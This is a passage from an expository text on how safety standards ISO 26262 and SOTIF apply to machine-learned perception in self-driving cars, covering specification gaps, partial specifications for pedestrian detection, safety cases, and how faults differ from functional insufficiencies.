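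Two clauses of Part 6 are at issue. Under clause 6.4.1, the software safety requirements must address every software function whose failure could violate a technical safety requirement. Under clause 8.4.3, the specification of each unit must describe its behaviour and internal design "to the level of detail necessary for their implementation". Salay and Czarnecki conclude that developers cannot meet either clause as written for a learned perception component. Their argument has three premises:

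1. The V model works only if developers state a component's safety requirements completely, so that they can check each refinement against the description above it.
2. Perception in traffic depends on human categories such as "pedestrian", which rules capture only in part.
3. A training set is finite and does not settle the right answer for inputs outside it.

### The 2012 paper on driver assistance

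The argument goes back to a 2012 paper about driver assistance in general, written by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* examines what justifies each step down the left side of the V. It calls this justification a deductive model, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that lead from one description of the system to the next, more detailed one. For example, engineers might refine the goal of preventing unintended activation of the emergency brake to "the brake must not come on if no obstacle is detected". Even this seemingly trivial step assumes that braking is unintended exactly when there is no obstacle.

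The deductive model for anti-lock brakes and stability control is physics, which is complete enough for engineers to derive a full technical specification. Object recognition has no such model because nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes. Engineers instead choose distinguishing features, collect samples and generalise from them. Even thousands of hours of classified driving video may cover only a tiny part of all driving situations. Spanfelner and colleagues call a model built this way underspecified.

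Machine learning breaks the chain of refinement from safety goals to software. The safety goals and system requirements concern a particular function, such as braking for obstacles. At the lower levels, however, developers choose a general-purpose algorithm that fits the expected complexity of the problem, and it becomes specific to the function only when they tune its parameters. Tests at these levels can therefore show that the developers implemented the algorithm correctly, but not that the car meets its safety goal. Even testing every neuron in a neural network does not show that the network has learned what matters on the road.

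Spanfelner and colleagues thought that older systems had the problem too. They cite a 2009 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about an airbag whose developers had equated an accident with a certain acceleration in a certain direction. A pothole produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and an accident followed. As far as they could tell, no implementation error caused it. Engineers can study an oversimplified model like this one beforehand and estimate how small the ambiguous range is, but they cannot judge the effect of an underspecified model in advance because it does not yet exist when they make the main design decisions.

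They proposed a statistical method to limit the harm from the specification gap without closing it. They looked at IEC 61496-4-2, a standard for vision-based protective devices on machinery that covers the recognition of people in factories, but found that it did not transfer directly to cars. Under their proposal, the developers of a video system would identify the factors that disturb object recognition, combine them in a test suite, measure the rate of false detections, and use that rate to estimate how often the whole system violates the safety goal. The developers would then compare this estimate with an accepted rate and monitor the cars after release.

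### Do the premises hold?

The demand for completeness comes from the need to trace a detector's behaviour back to a hazard. To do this, an assessor needs some level of description between "do not hit pedestrians" and a million weights. The wording of the two clauses leaves room for doubt, because neither contains the word "complete" as Salay and Czarnecki restate them. A company could even argue that labelled images and a network design are all the detail necessary for implementation, since engineers can build a detector from them. But this reading would defeat the purpose of the V model, because it would leave the assessor without that intermediate description.

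The specification gap is narrower than it seems. ISO 26262 requires a specification only for functions that can violate a safety requirement. If a detector returns both boxes around objects and a class for each one, but only the boxes matter for safety, the developers need not specify the classification as rigorously. Salay and colleagues also pointed out in 2017 that a high-level requirement can be complete even if it is abstract. "Identify pedestrians" is such a requirement, and an assessor can trace it to a hazard. The gap appears one level below, where developers have to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

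The premise about human categories is weaker than its wording suggests. Salay and colleagues called some perception functions "inherently unspecifiable" and cited a psychology review in support, Rouder and Ratcliff's *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* (2006). The review covers research on whether people classify things by abstract rules or by comparison with remembered examples, and finds that the experimental data do not support either theory exclusively. People use rules when items are easy to confuse and examples when items are distinct. They may also start with rules and move to examples as they learn.

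These findings describe how people classify, but do not settle whether a definition exists. Most people recognise a triangle without going through its definition, even though geometry has an exact one. The better evidence that "pedestrian" lacks an exact definition is that proposed rules repeatedly turn out to have exceptions, such as a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm or a person whose head is hidden behind a sign. *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* also uses "pedestrian" as its example of a concept that is hard to specify.

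Spanfelner and colleagues attributed the specification gap to the world containing too many kinds of objects for anyone to describe, and did not mention human categories. More samples and more effort will narrow a gap caused by sheer number, but they won't settle cases where a category has no sharp boundary. For example, two careful labellers may disagree on whether somebody pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The developers have to decide such cases by convention and write the decision down for everyone who labels images.

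The premise about training sets holds for particular inputs. A specification, even a partial one, can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a training set covers only its own members. Training also cannot replace verification, because it fits the network to the examples by construction. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the risk with points taken from a sine curve. Engineers who have decided on a straight line can adjust its slope until it passes close to every point, although no straight line fits the whole curve. Examples do give some information about new inputs, since a good test set supports an estimate of how often the detector errs on similar images. But a test set cannot supply the correct answer for the next image, which ISO's reasoning about software requires.

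The specification gap does not depend on machine learning. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that sorts vehicles into "cars" and "others" by size and trajectory. Programmers can write it by hand and tune its thresholds by experiment, but they will still not have a specification that covers every vehicle. Spanfelner and colleagues mention machine learning as one of several ways to tune an underspecified model. A carmaker that replaced neural networks with handwritten image processing would therefore still have the specification gap, although its engineers could read the rules.

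### The decision gate

This is why Salay and Czarnecki's rule on whether to use learning at all, a decision gate labeled MLIN1, depends on whether developers can specify a safety requirement. In 2017 the group wrote only that ISO "can" require conventional programming for functions that developers can fully specify. The 2018 version makes programming mandatory wherever it can acceptably meet the requirement. Salay and Czarnecki justify this by citing the low maturity of learned components and the two obstacles behind the impact score.

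The requirement to detect all obstacles within ten metres passes this test, unlike the requirement to detect all pedestrians. If one component has to meet both, developers can split it into a programmed obstacle detector and a trained pedestrian detector.

Replacing the pedestrian requirement with the stricter one about obstacles does not always make the car safer. An obstacle detector may also report empty cardboard boxes, and braking hard for each one is itself hazardous. The word "acceptably" in the gate has to cover this trade-off, and Salay and Czarnecki do not say how to measure it.

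Even with an exact definition of "obstacle", a sensor signal may not show whether one is present. Spanfelner and colleagues describe an emergency brake that relies on radar alone, which does not capture the height of objects, so the system may mistake a drink can or a gully cover for a car. It would also brake for the dummy cars used in tests, which resemble real cars to the sensor but do no damage in a collision. The developers could restrict the function to moving objects, which would make it less useful, or show that such situations are rare enough to tolerate. Adding a lidar helps with the cans, but the developers still have to justify inferring obstacles from reflections. At the gate, a function with a clear requirement therefore goes to programmers, and engineers can at least analyse the remaining gap between the requirement and the sensor data before the software exists.

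### Partial specifications

For functions that fail the test, Salay and Czarnecki ask in the reworded clause 6.4.1 for the strongest partial specification, meaning the one that leaves as little as possible for learning to decide. The partial specification constrains every input-output pair of *F*, the function that a learned component computes from inputs *I* to outputs.

The general form comes from conventional software engineering. A precondition *pre* says which inputs the constraint covers, and a postcondition *post* says what must be true of the output:

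for all *I*: *I* ⊨ *pre* ⇒ (*I*, *F*(*I*)) ⊨ *post*

⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial specification may allow several, but it must allow at least one, since otherwise no component could comply.

Many perception functions are classifiers, which simplifies the form. Let *F* answer "yes" if an image shows a pedestrian and "no" otherwise. Developers can then state two kinds of condition:

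- Sufficient condition: *I* ⊨ *C*<sub>suf</sub> ⇒ *F*(*I*) = yes
- Necessary condition: *F*(*I*) = yes ⇒ *I* ⊨ *C*<sub>nec</sub>

Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition, Ped1, is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected, and is standing. Their necessary condition, Ped2, is that the object is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. The 2017 paper had put the limit at 9 feet. The two conditions can be applied to four objects:

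| Object | Ped1 | Ped2 | Answer the conditions allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in full view | Met | Met | Yes |
| Person in a wheelchair | Not met | Met | Yes or no |
| Lorry 12 feet high | Not met | Not met | No |
| Statue of a standing man, 10 feet high | Met | Not met | None |

The specification does not cover the wheelchair user, so the network's output depends on what it learned. The two conditions contradict each other on the statue, because Ped1 requires "yes" and Ped2 requires "no". Salay and Czarnecki present the conditions as separate illustrations, and a height limit in Ped1 would remove the conflict. Still, the example shows that formal conditions let engineers find such conflicts on paper before training.

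Ped1 and Ped2 are also less certain than their formulas suggest. Salay and Czarnecki say the conditions hold "with high likelihood", but their own definition requires a partial specification to hold for all pairs. A shop-window mannequin satisfies Ped1, and a person on stilts may violate Ped2.

Ped2 never requires the detector to report anyone, so it can only reduce false alarms. Only a sufficient condition such as Ped1 can rule out missed pedestrians. These are usually the more serious error in a driverless car, so Ped1 is more valuable.

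Another way to constrain a function is to say how its output must behave when the input changes. An equivariant is a pair of functions, *g* on the inputs and *g′* on the outputs, such that

for all *I*: *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *g′*(*F*(*I*))

If *g′* leaves the output as it is, the formula reduces to *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*), and *g* is called an invariant. For example, if *g* moves the content of an image one pixel to the right, it is an invariant for a classifier that answers only yes or no, because a pedestrian who has moved is still a pedestrian. The braking example needs an equivariant, because its detector returns a position for each person, and those positions must move with the image. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest invariance to snow, lighting, season and clutter.

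Taken literally, the formula is too strict. After as many one-pixel shifts as the image is wide, the pedestrian has left the frame, but the classifier must still report one because its answer has to stay the same after each shift. If each shift fills the free column with black, every image ends up completely black, so only a classifier that gives the same answer to all images can satisfy the formula. Snow thick enough to hide the person causes a similar problem. Developers therefore need a precondition that the pedestrian remains in view. They can check it on labelled images, where the person is marked, but not on new images on the road.

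Salay and Czarnecki also mention looser kinds of prior knowledge. If the heights of pedestrians follow a known distribution, engineers can compare it with the heights in a large set of detections. A mismatch shows that something in the data or the detector deserves attention, but not which detection is wrong. Other possible constraints are an outline that every pedestrian must fit into and the situation around the object, for instance that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. They returned to the subject in 2019 and argued that complete specifications may be impossible for such functions, but that partial ones are typically available.

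### The grounding problem

A condition is useful only if somebody, or some program, can check whether an image satisfies it. Salay and Czarnecki translate Ped1 into first-order logic, a formal language of objects and their properties:

Ped1(*I*) ≡ Object(*I*) ∧ ∃ *l*, *l′*, *t*, *a*, *a′*, *h* ∈ *I* : Leg(*l*) ∧ Leg(*l′*) ∧ Torso(*t*) ∧ Arm(*a*) ∧ Arm(*a′*) ∧ Head(*h*) ∧ Connected(*l*, *l′*, *t*, *a*, *a′*) ∧ *l* ≠ *l′* ∧ *a* ≠ *a′*

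In words, the image contains two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and the parts are connected, except that the head need not be attached. The formula also omits the standing posture, so it is weaker than the English sentence. A computer can easily process the logical symbols, but its input is pixels. To decide whether a patch of pixels is a leg, an arm, a torso or a head, it needs definitions of those terms, which are as hard to give as a definition of "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science.

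Salay and Czarnecki propose expressing the specification in a language closer to the input. A wire-frame figure with joints, for example, captures what people mean by a body, and software can compare it with an image. They cite the Deformable Part Model, which researchers had used successfully to detect pedestrians. It still learns part of its content from examples, starting from a seed model that people provide, but Salay and Czarnecki accept it as a specification because people can inspect the result. In their view, a specification need not be text in a conventional language, but it must describe a large set of cases at once, have a formally defined meaning, let people see its limits, and allow automated reasoning.

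Deriving part of the specification from training examples loosens the idea of a specification considerably. An assessor who compares a neural network with such a specification is comparing one learned model with another. The comparison still helps, because people can inspect one of the models, but it cannot provide the independent standard that the V model requires.

The height limit only partly avoids this problem. "Less than 8 feet" is a numerical test that doesn't require a definition of a leg. But a distant lorry and a nearby child may fill the same number of pixels, so the software also needs the distance to the object, from a second sensor or a geometric estimate. An error in that distance makes the calculated height wrong.

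### Where constraints enter, and how far developers can enforce them

Salay and Czarnecki identify five points in development at which a partial specification can help. Here they are with the conditions from above:

| Point | Use in the pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Data sets | Look for errors where a labelled pedestrian is 10 feet tall; add artificial snow to an image and keep its label |
| Choice of model | Choose a type of network that treats a pattern alike wherever it appears in the image |
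| Training | Penalise the network in the loss function whenever it reports a pedestrian over the height limit |
| Verification | Search the trained network for an input that violates the limit, or prove that none exists |
| Operation | Compare each detection with the limit while the car is driving |

These methods differ in how much certainty they offer. Adding artificial snow to training images gives the network more examples of what it should do, but still only a finite number. A penalty in the loss function makes violations less frequent during training but doesn't rule them out afterwards. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki judged that research on building such knowledge into training was at a very early stage.

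They considered it most effective to choose a model with the constraint built in. Convolutional neural networks, the usual type for images, apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes them suitable when an object's position should not matter. Researchers had also designed networks that handle rotation, and a method that extends the idea to any set of discrete symmetries of the input. Shifts and rotations are simple operations on a grid of pixels, but the effects of snow and winter light depend on the scene in front of the camera, so a designer cannot build them into the filters in the same way.

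Verification has the most potential, since a proof would cover inputs that nobody collected. Katz and colleagues had presented a solver that can check properties of deep networks, and Salay and Czarnecki cite it as a step in this direction. For a formal proof, however, engineers must first express the partial specification in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, then show that it follows logically from the trained network. They can express a limit on the size of a reported box this way, but not "every standing person gets a box", because the grounding problem leaves them without a formula for a standing person. Faster solvers will extend proofs to larger networks, but they will not supply that formula.

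A check during operation is the easiest to build, but it can do harm. In 2017, Salay and colleagues suggested using the limit on pedestrian height to filter out false positives. If the distance estimate is wrong, however, the filter may discard a real pedestrian detection, and the car will not brake. Developers could instead treat a violation of the limit as a sign of a fault and have the car respond cautiously.

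### The semantic gap

A carmaker can also write a precise requirement that fails to express what it wanted. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between the implicit intentions behind a system and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They took the definition from a 2015 workshop paper on safety requirements for autonomous vehicles. The semantic gap includes the specification gap, which concerns a component that nobody can fully specify, but it also covers the whole system and the decisions it makes.

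Burton and colleagues, who come from engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, connect this gap with two others that may follow from it. After an accident, there may be nobody who deserves the moral blame and nobody who is liable to compensate the victim. They trace all three gaps to the same causes. City traffic is complex and keeps changing, partly because people adapt their behaviour to automated cars. The system is also complex, with several kinds of sensors and algorithms that must predict the intentions of others. It also takes over decisions that used to rely on human judgement. For example, a driver may cross a solid line to pass an obstacle because waiting behind it would hold up traffic and risk a rear-end collision. The intention is clear to any driver, but it is very hard to write a rule for when a car may break a traffic law.

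Burton and colleagues also explain why learning does not close the gap. Carmakers turn to neural networks because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like, but they still need that description to show that the trained network does what they intended. The paper calls this a "no free lunch" effect. In its example, a network classifies part of a video frame as a pedestrian with 83 per cent probability. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object a 26 per cent probability of being a human and a 67 per cent probability of being a road sign. Without a specification, there is no defined limit on how much the output may change between frames.

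Burton and colleagues' survey of practice found that developers narrowed the gap mainly by limiting what the car had to do. Some systems drove only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, while others stayed within mapped districts of a city. Developers also gave learned components less responsibility by adding parallel sensors and plausibility checks, which made the system more expensive, or by keeping a human driver ready to take over. Burton and colleagues expected companies to relax these limits step by step as they gathered evidence from operation.

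The same trade-off appears in their medical example, AI Clinician, a learned system that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses only the data in the electronic patient record, which makes its task easier to define. But some fluid losses are never recorded, and the system may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can tell that the patient already has too much.

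Two of the group, Burton and McDermid (2023), later placed the problem within SOTIF. In *Closing the gaps*, they attribute the uncertainty in assuring automated driving to growing complexity and regard the risks covered by ISO 21448 as particularly affected. The gaps were still open at the end of 2025. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, set out extensions to conventional safety assurance for AI-based autonomous systems, meant to bring confidence in them closer to the level for conventional safety-critical systems. They claim only that combining these extensions within one framework may go some way towards reducing the gaps.

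## Malfunction and functional insufficiency

ISO 26262 applies to malfunctions and SOTIF to functional insufficiencies, where a system works as built but its capabilities fall short. When a detector misses a person, engineers cannot easily tell which of the two has occurred if nobody has fully specified what a pedestrian looks like. Researchers who wrote about learned components between 2017 and 2020 drew the line in different places.

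### What each standard counts as a source of harm

In the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which Salay and colleagues quote, something counts as a hazard only if the harm could come from "malfunctioning behaviour" of the item, meaning the system that carries out a vehicle function such as emergency braking. An item malfunctions if it fails or if its behaviour departs from its design intent.

According to Henriksson and colleagues, ISO/PAS 21448, the SOTIF document of January 2019, concerns "hazards resulting from functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality". Their example is an object detector that misclassifies an object. They add that to reduce such hazards systematically, the learned component needs numerical requirements as well as the qualitative instruments of ISO 26262. Gauerhof's LMU Munich dissertation, *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated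 driving* (2024), traces functional insufficiencies to an unsuitable specification of the whole system or to technical limits in what the developers built. She writes that SOTIF also covers hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Gauerhof takes the older terms fault, error and failure from the literature on dependable computing. Together with the two SOTIF terms they look like this for the braking function:

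| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The presumed cause of an error | A programmer confuses feet with metres |
| Error | A state of the system that deviates from the correct one | The software holds a wrong distance to the pedestrian |
| Failure | The event in which the system does not deliver the correct service | The car does not brake |
| Functional insufficiency | A weakness in the specification or performance of a function | The detector copes badly with glare |
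| Triggering condition | A condition in the environment that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour | A pedestrian stands against a low sun |

A fault can need a trigger just as an insufficiency does, since a programming mistake can lie dormant for years until an unusual input reaches it. Engineers can tell the two apart by checking whether the product matches its design. A fault is a departure from the design, such as a wrong unit in the code, while an insufficiency is a shortcoming in the design itself, which the product follows correctly.

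Authors did not use these terms uniformly. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper on deep neural networks (DNNs) in highly automated driving (HAD), uses "triggering event" instead of "triggering condition". It also calls a wrong detection a "measurable malfunction" of the network, although its subject is the insufficiencies that SOTIF distinguishes from malfunctions.

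### Do learned components fail in new ways?

Salay and colleagues answered this question differently for faults and for failures. They found that some faults earlier authors had catalogued as peculiar to neural networks are not unique to them. If a neuron in a working network randomly changes its connections, for example, the cause is an ordinary fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's layout, learning algorithm or training set are specific to machine learning, and developers need specialized tools to find them.

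They see nothing new in the failures because, they argue, a fault of any kind can only raise the error rate of the finished component. The failure analysis ISO 26262 recommends can therefore stay as it is. Such an analysis may list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences for the car.

The argument is sound for that kind of analysis. If the detector misses a person, the car fails to brake whether the detector was programmed or trained. Programmed software can also make all the errors that Sämann and colleagues list: false alarms, missed objects, wrong sizes or positions, unreliable confidence scores and late results.

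The argument leaves out how the failures are distributed. Suppose one in 500 pedestrians in a test set uses a wheelchair, and a fault in the training set makes the detector miss all of them. The overall miss rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points, which an engineer could take for noise, even though the miss rate for wheelchair users is 100 per cent. A programming mistake can be just as selective, but a reviewer might find the line of code that mishandles wheelchairs. A neural network has no such line, so developers must already suspect a problem with wheelchairs to test for it. They can keep the same failure analysis but need a different way to search for failures.

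### Harm without a malfunction

Salay and colleagues recommended the wider definition of hazard to cover cases such as a driver who trusts a steering assistant too much. They thought it too simple to treat this as foreseeable misuse, which ISO 26262 already requires developers to mitigate. As the assistance improves, more depends on the driver in the rare moments when it goes wrong, and by then the driver may have lost skill through normal use of the system, which is not misuse.

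A note in ISO 26262 restricts its definition of hazard to the scope of the standard and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general definition. Salay and colleagues recommended a small change in wording that would broaden the definition to include complex interactions between people and the vehicle. The methods for finding such hazards would draw on research into how drivers adapt to assistance systems and how people interact with robots. One study they cite examined whether a robot's style of behaviour affects how much people trust it.

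Gauerhof describes a crash in which Tesla's Autopilot, an assistance system, misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin. The driver was not steering and died in the collision. Gauerhof writes that many users rely on Autopilot as if it were a self-driving system. If the software ran as its developers had built it, neither the misclassification nor the driver's reliance on Autopilot was a malfunction, so the 2011 definition of hazard covered neither.

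One can also argue for leaving the definition alone. The ASIL of a hazard determines how rigorously developers must guard against faults, but code inspection and redundant memory don't stop a driver from trusting the car too much. A separate standard can prescribe measures that do help, such as a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. SOTIF was written as a separate document and includes foreseeable misuse. Loss of skill fits its definition less easily, unless a function that reduces its driver's skill counts as insufficient in itself.

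### A safety case for a detector that will sometimes be wrong

While Salay and colleagues looked for ways to amend ISO 26262, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, argued for the safety of a learned component from first principles. Compliance with a standard was only one part of their argument. Their example is a convolutional network that detects objects in camera images for collision avoidance in a self-driving car. They diagrammed the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, evidence, context and the strategy that breaks a claim into smaller ones.

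The top claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in the object detector is acceptable. It does not cover programming mistakes or hardware faults, so the carmaker needs a second argument for those, for example one based on ISO 26262.

"Acceptable" has no meaning until the detector's requirements are specified. A typical requirement in the paper is to locate persons from a distance of X1, with a lateral accuracy of X2, a miss rate of X3 and a false alarm rate of X4. X1 to X4 may be functions instead of fixed values, because the required distance, for example, increases with the car's speed. The required accuracy may depend on the narrowest thing the detector has to find, such as an infant's leg.

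These numbers hold only if assumptions about the rest of the car and its surroundings are true. One is that the car can still react to a person it detects only ten metres ahead. Others concern the kinds of objects on the road, how often they occur, and whether the camera has enough resolution to show a person at 100 metres. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann recommend writing down such assumptions for every component, like the terms of a contract, so that engineers can check each one.

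The argument then takes known causes of insufficiency in learned functions and turns each into a claim that the developers have dealt with it:

| Claim | Cause behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it | Critical situations are too rare or too dangerous to collect | A child suddenly appears on the road |
| The detector copes with a shifting environment | The world drifts away from the training data | Clothing changes, and drivers adapt to self-driving cars |
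| The detector behaves uniformly over critical situations | Two images that look alike to a person get different answers | An adversarial example, which somebody has altered slightly to deceive the network |
| The detector copes with differences between the training computer and the car | The network depends on hidden features of the training environment | The car uses a different image filter |
| The detector copes with changes to the system around it | The network depends on one particular set-up | A new lens or a different mounting height |

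The last claim also covers updates. A new version must safely handle every situation that the old version did, even if its average performance is better.

The evidence comes from measuring how well the training data cover the situations on the road, explaining what the network has learned, estimating its uncertainty, black-box testing, and checking its outputs while the car drives. Each claim needs more than one of these kinds of evidence. Uncertainty estimates can point to a cause because they separate noise in the observation, which more training data cannot remove, from uncertainty in the model itself. High model uncertainty for one kind of input, such as images of wheelchairs, may mean that the training data contain too few examples of it. Some evidence also depends on a new assumption, so testers who use computer-generated images, for instance, must argue that the results carry over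 to real roads.

The structure has two weak points. It assumes that the chosen type of network can meet the requirements, given the right settings and training data, and developers can confirm this only by training a network that does meet them. Its claims also come from a list of causes that earlier authors had found, so the argument omits any cause not on that list. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann wrote that completing their safety case would require entirely new verification techniques and an industry consensus on acceptable risk. The values behind the letters also remained a problem, and a later chapter by Burton, Hellert and colleagues is about the challenge of deriving suitable acceptance criteria for a learned function.

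### Where the intention gets lost

The 2017 argument starts from existing requirements. *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving* (Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, 2018) includes the writing of the requirements in the argument. The three engineers, from Bosch's corporate research, used pedestrian detection as their example, and their top claim is that the learned function meets its intended functionality. They explicitly treat functional insufficiency and "performance limitation" as the same thing. Such a limitation can arise in a system without internal faults, for example when cold fog blurs the camera image and ices up the radar.

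They group the causes by where the developers' intention gets lost, and set validation targets for each group. A validation target is a statement that the developers must support with evidence before claiming that the function works as intended. They set 15 targets and suggest 34 kinds of evidence.

| Where the intention gets lost | Targets | Example of a target | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
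| Underspecification: the intended function is more varied than the written one | 3 | The developers know the environment well enough | A hazard analysis that also looks for low sun, fog and reflective surfaces |
| Semantic gap: developers rely on unstated knowledge when they judge whether a safety goal is met | 3 | The description of the pedestrian classes is accurate enough | Validation data that include all variants of each class |
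| Deductive gap: invalid assumptions at one level of the design lead to unintended behaviour | 9 | The developers have sufficiently reduced underfitting (learning too little from the data) | A minimum amount of training data for each variant |

A gap in the specification can lead to a gap in the training data. If the specification does not mention firefighters, for example, the people who collect images may not look for any. The network then trains without them and may not recognise one on the road. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton therefore regard work on the specification as a precondition for the nine targets that concern the network and its data.

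Gauerhof, Munk and Burton rejected the idea of validating a car by driving it a certain distance, because a safe journey does not cover every environmental condition. For the same reason, validation data need not include situations in proportion to how often they occur. Rare critical situations need adequate coverage, and people must label the attributes that testers want to examine. They mention age, gender and race, so that testers can check whether the detector serves some groups worse than others. Testers also cannot calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users unless someone has labeled them in the images.

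Most of the targets contain the word "sufficiently" without a threshold, and the requirements again use letters in place of numbers, such as fewer than W2 missed pedestrians per 1,000 frames. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton acknowledged that their diagram lacked a justification that closing the three gaps is enough. They also left open how much each kind of evidence contributes, and noted that the industry had not agreed on how much evidence would be enough.

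### Causes, errors and failures in one chain

In 2020 Sämann, of the car supplier Valeo, and Schlicht and Hüger, of Volkswagen, described how a weakness in a neural network can make a car dangerous. In their account, an insufficiency is a systematic, latent weakness of the network. When an input exposes the weakness, the network makes an error, such as missing a pedestrian. If the situation is critical, the error becomes a failure of the whole driving system. Missing a person far from the road is an error but need not become a failure.

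This vocabulary removes part of the apparent dispute with Salay and colleagues, who called any wrong output of the component a failure and described this as the only type of failure. Sämann and colleagues call it an error. Both groups can agree that errors look ordinary from outside, but they differ on the cause. Salay and colleagues look for a fault, while Sämann and colleagues look for a weakness that the network has even if nobody made a mistake.

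Sämann and colleagues trace the weaknesses to two kinds of reason, which they compare to nature and nurture. Inherited reasons lie in the principles of current AI technology, which may be unable to reproduce common sense. They accept these as given. Acquired reasons lie in the choices of the developers: how they specify the data and the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system has to work), how they arrange the network's layers, and how they train it and process its output. Mistakes in these steps make the inherited weaknesses worse. The scheme sorts the weaknesses into five kinds:

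- **Generalisation:** a network trained on European cities does worse in Asian ones.
- **Robustness:** dust, raindrops or smashed insects on the lens reduce performance.
- **Explainability:** nobody can rigorously say which features of the image led to an answer.
- **Plausibility:** the network reports pedestrians of impossible size, or is very confident in a wrong answer.
- **Efficiency:** the network needs so much computing power that the car has little room for a second, redundant one.

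Sämann and colleagues claim that the five kinds of insufficiency cover the subject comprehensively, but they do not show it. The list also mixes causes of failure with things that make failures harder to explain. Poor generalisation meets their definition of an insufficiency because it can make the network miss a person on certain images, but a lack of explainability only makes the reason for a miss harder to find.

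Because the weaknesses are latent, developers have to search for the inputs that expose them. Gauerhof and colleagues did this for a small pedestrian detector, using a public set of 346 video clips from North America and Europe. Physics limits how much consecutive video frames can differ, so the team looked for errors that recurred throughout a sequence and then checked what the faulty sequences had in common. A recurring error suggests that the network learned something wrong or never learned something, rather than that it lacks robustness. They found ten categories of error they could assign to known triggering conditions.

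### One missed wheelchair user

An example shows how these approaches differ. A driverless car approaches a person in a wheelchair who is crossing the road, its detector misses them, and the car does not brake. Suppose investigators consider four possible causes. Labellers may have marked wheelchair users in the training images as bicycles. The requirement may never have mentioned wheelchairs. The training set may have contained too few wheelchair users. Or a bit may have flipped in the memory that holds the network's weights, changing one of them.

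None of the four papers discusses this case, so the table applies their definitions to it. ISO 26262 covers the entries that begin with "fault", and SOTIF covers those that begin with "insufficiency".

| Cause | Salay and colleagues | Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann | Gauerhof, Munk and Burton | Sämann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images | Fault in the training set | Insufficiency: the data do not reflect the environment | Insufficiency: semantic or deductive gap | Insufficiency with an acquired reason |
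| No mention of wheelchairs | Fault only if a broader requirement covers them | Insufficiency: the target function is inadequate | Insufficiency: underspecification | Insufficiency with an acquired reason |
| Too few examples | Fault in the training set | Insufficiency: undertrained situation | Insufficiency: deductive gap | Insufficiency with an acquired reason |
| Flipped bit | Fault, only apparently special to learning | Fault in the hardware | Fault inside the system | Fault, outside the scheme |

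All four approaches treat the flipped bit as a random hardware failure, which ISO 26262 covers. The car no longer contains the network that its developers released. Investigators can confirm the cause by comparing the weights in the car with the released copy and running the recorded image through an intact network. If the intact network detects the wheelchair user, the failure affected only this car. With any of the other three causes, every car with the same software would miss the wheelchair user in the same image.

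The authors disagree most sharply about mislabelled images. If the labelling guide says that a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian, a labeller who marks one as a bicycle has made a mistake much like a programmer's, and the product departs from its design. This supports the view of Salay and colleagues that the training set contains a fault. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, however, write that the training data can be seen as an encoded form of the functional specification. On that reading, the network learned exactly what its specification contained, and the specification was poor. Whether a wrong label is a fault therefore depends on whether the training data belong to the product or to its specification. Where a written guide exists, the view of Salay and colleagues is more convincing, because investigators can check the label against the guide. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann do not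 keep strictly to their own reading, since they list defects in training software among the causes of insufficiency, and a software defect is a fault.

The missing requirement is the clearest case for SOTIF, because the developers built what the document described and the document was inadequate. Salay and colleagues could reply that "identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement and that a wheelchair user is a pedestrian, so the car did depart from its design intent. But they also wanted to accept partial specifications instead of demanding complete ones. Their example of a partial specification, that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, can only filter out false alarms, so a detector that reports no pedestrians would comply with it.

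When a model has too few training examples, whether the problem counts as a malfunction or a functional insufficiency can depend on whether the requirements specify a number. If they call for 500 images of wheelchair users and the team collected 50, the team has violated a requirement, and ISO 26262 can be used to treat the shortfall as a development fault. If they give no number, the same 50 images are a functional insufficiency. A company that writes fewer requirements would therefore have fewer malfunctions on paper, without making wheelchair users any safer. Because the distinction depends on the specified design, it works poorly for functions that nobody can fully specify.

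A carmaker can avoid the problem by applying both standards to the learned component, as the 2017 safety case implies with its separate argument for faults. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) wrote of the severe consequences of "failures and insufficiencies" together, and called for a convincing assurance case that learned functions meet their safety requirements. The remedy still depends on the type of cause. A second labeller can catch a pedestrian mislabelled as a bicycle, but checking existing labels will not supply the missing images of wheelchairs.

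There was little guidance in 2020 even for the cases that clearly belong to SOTIF. Sämann and colleagues pointed out that the 2019 document covered machine learning only up to SAE Level 2, with the driver as the fallback. They found even this material too general to use in practice and recommended new standards or extensions to existing ones. For the driverless car in the example, the SOTIF document had a term for three of the four causes but no guidance on the learned component behind them.

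## Dependence on training and test data

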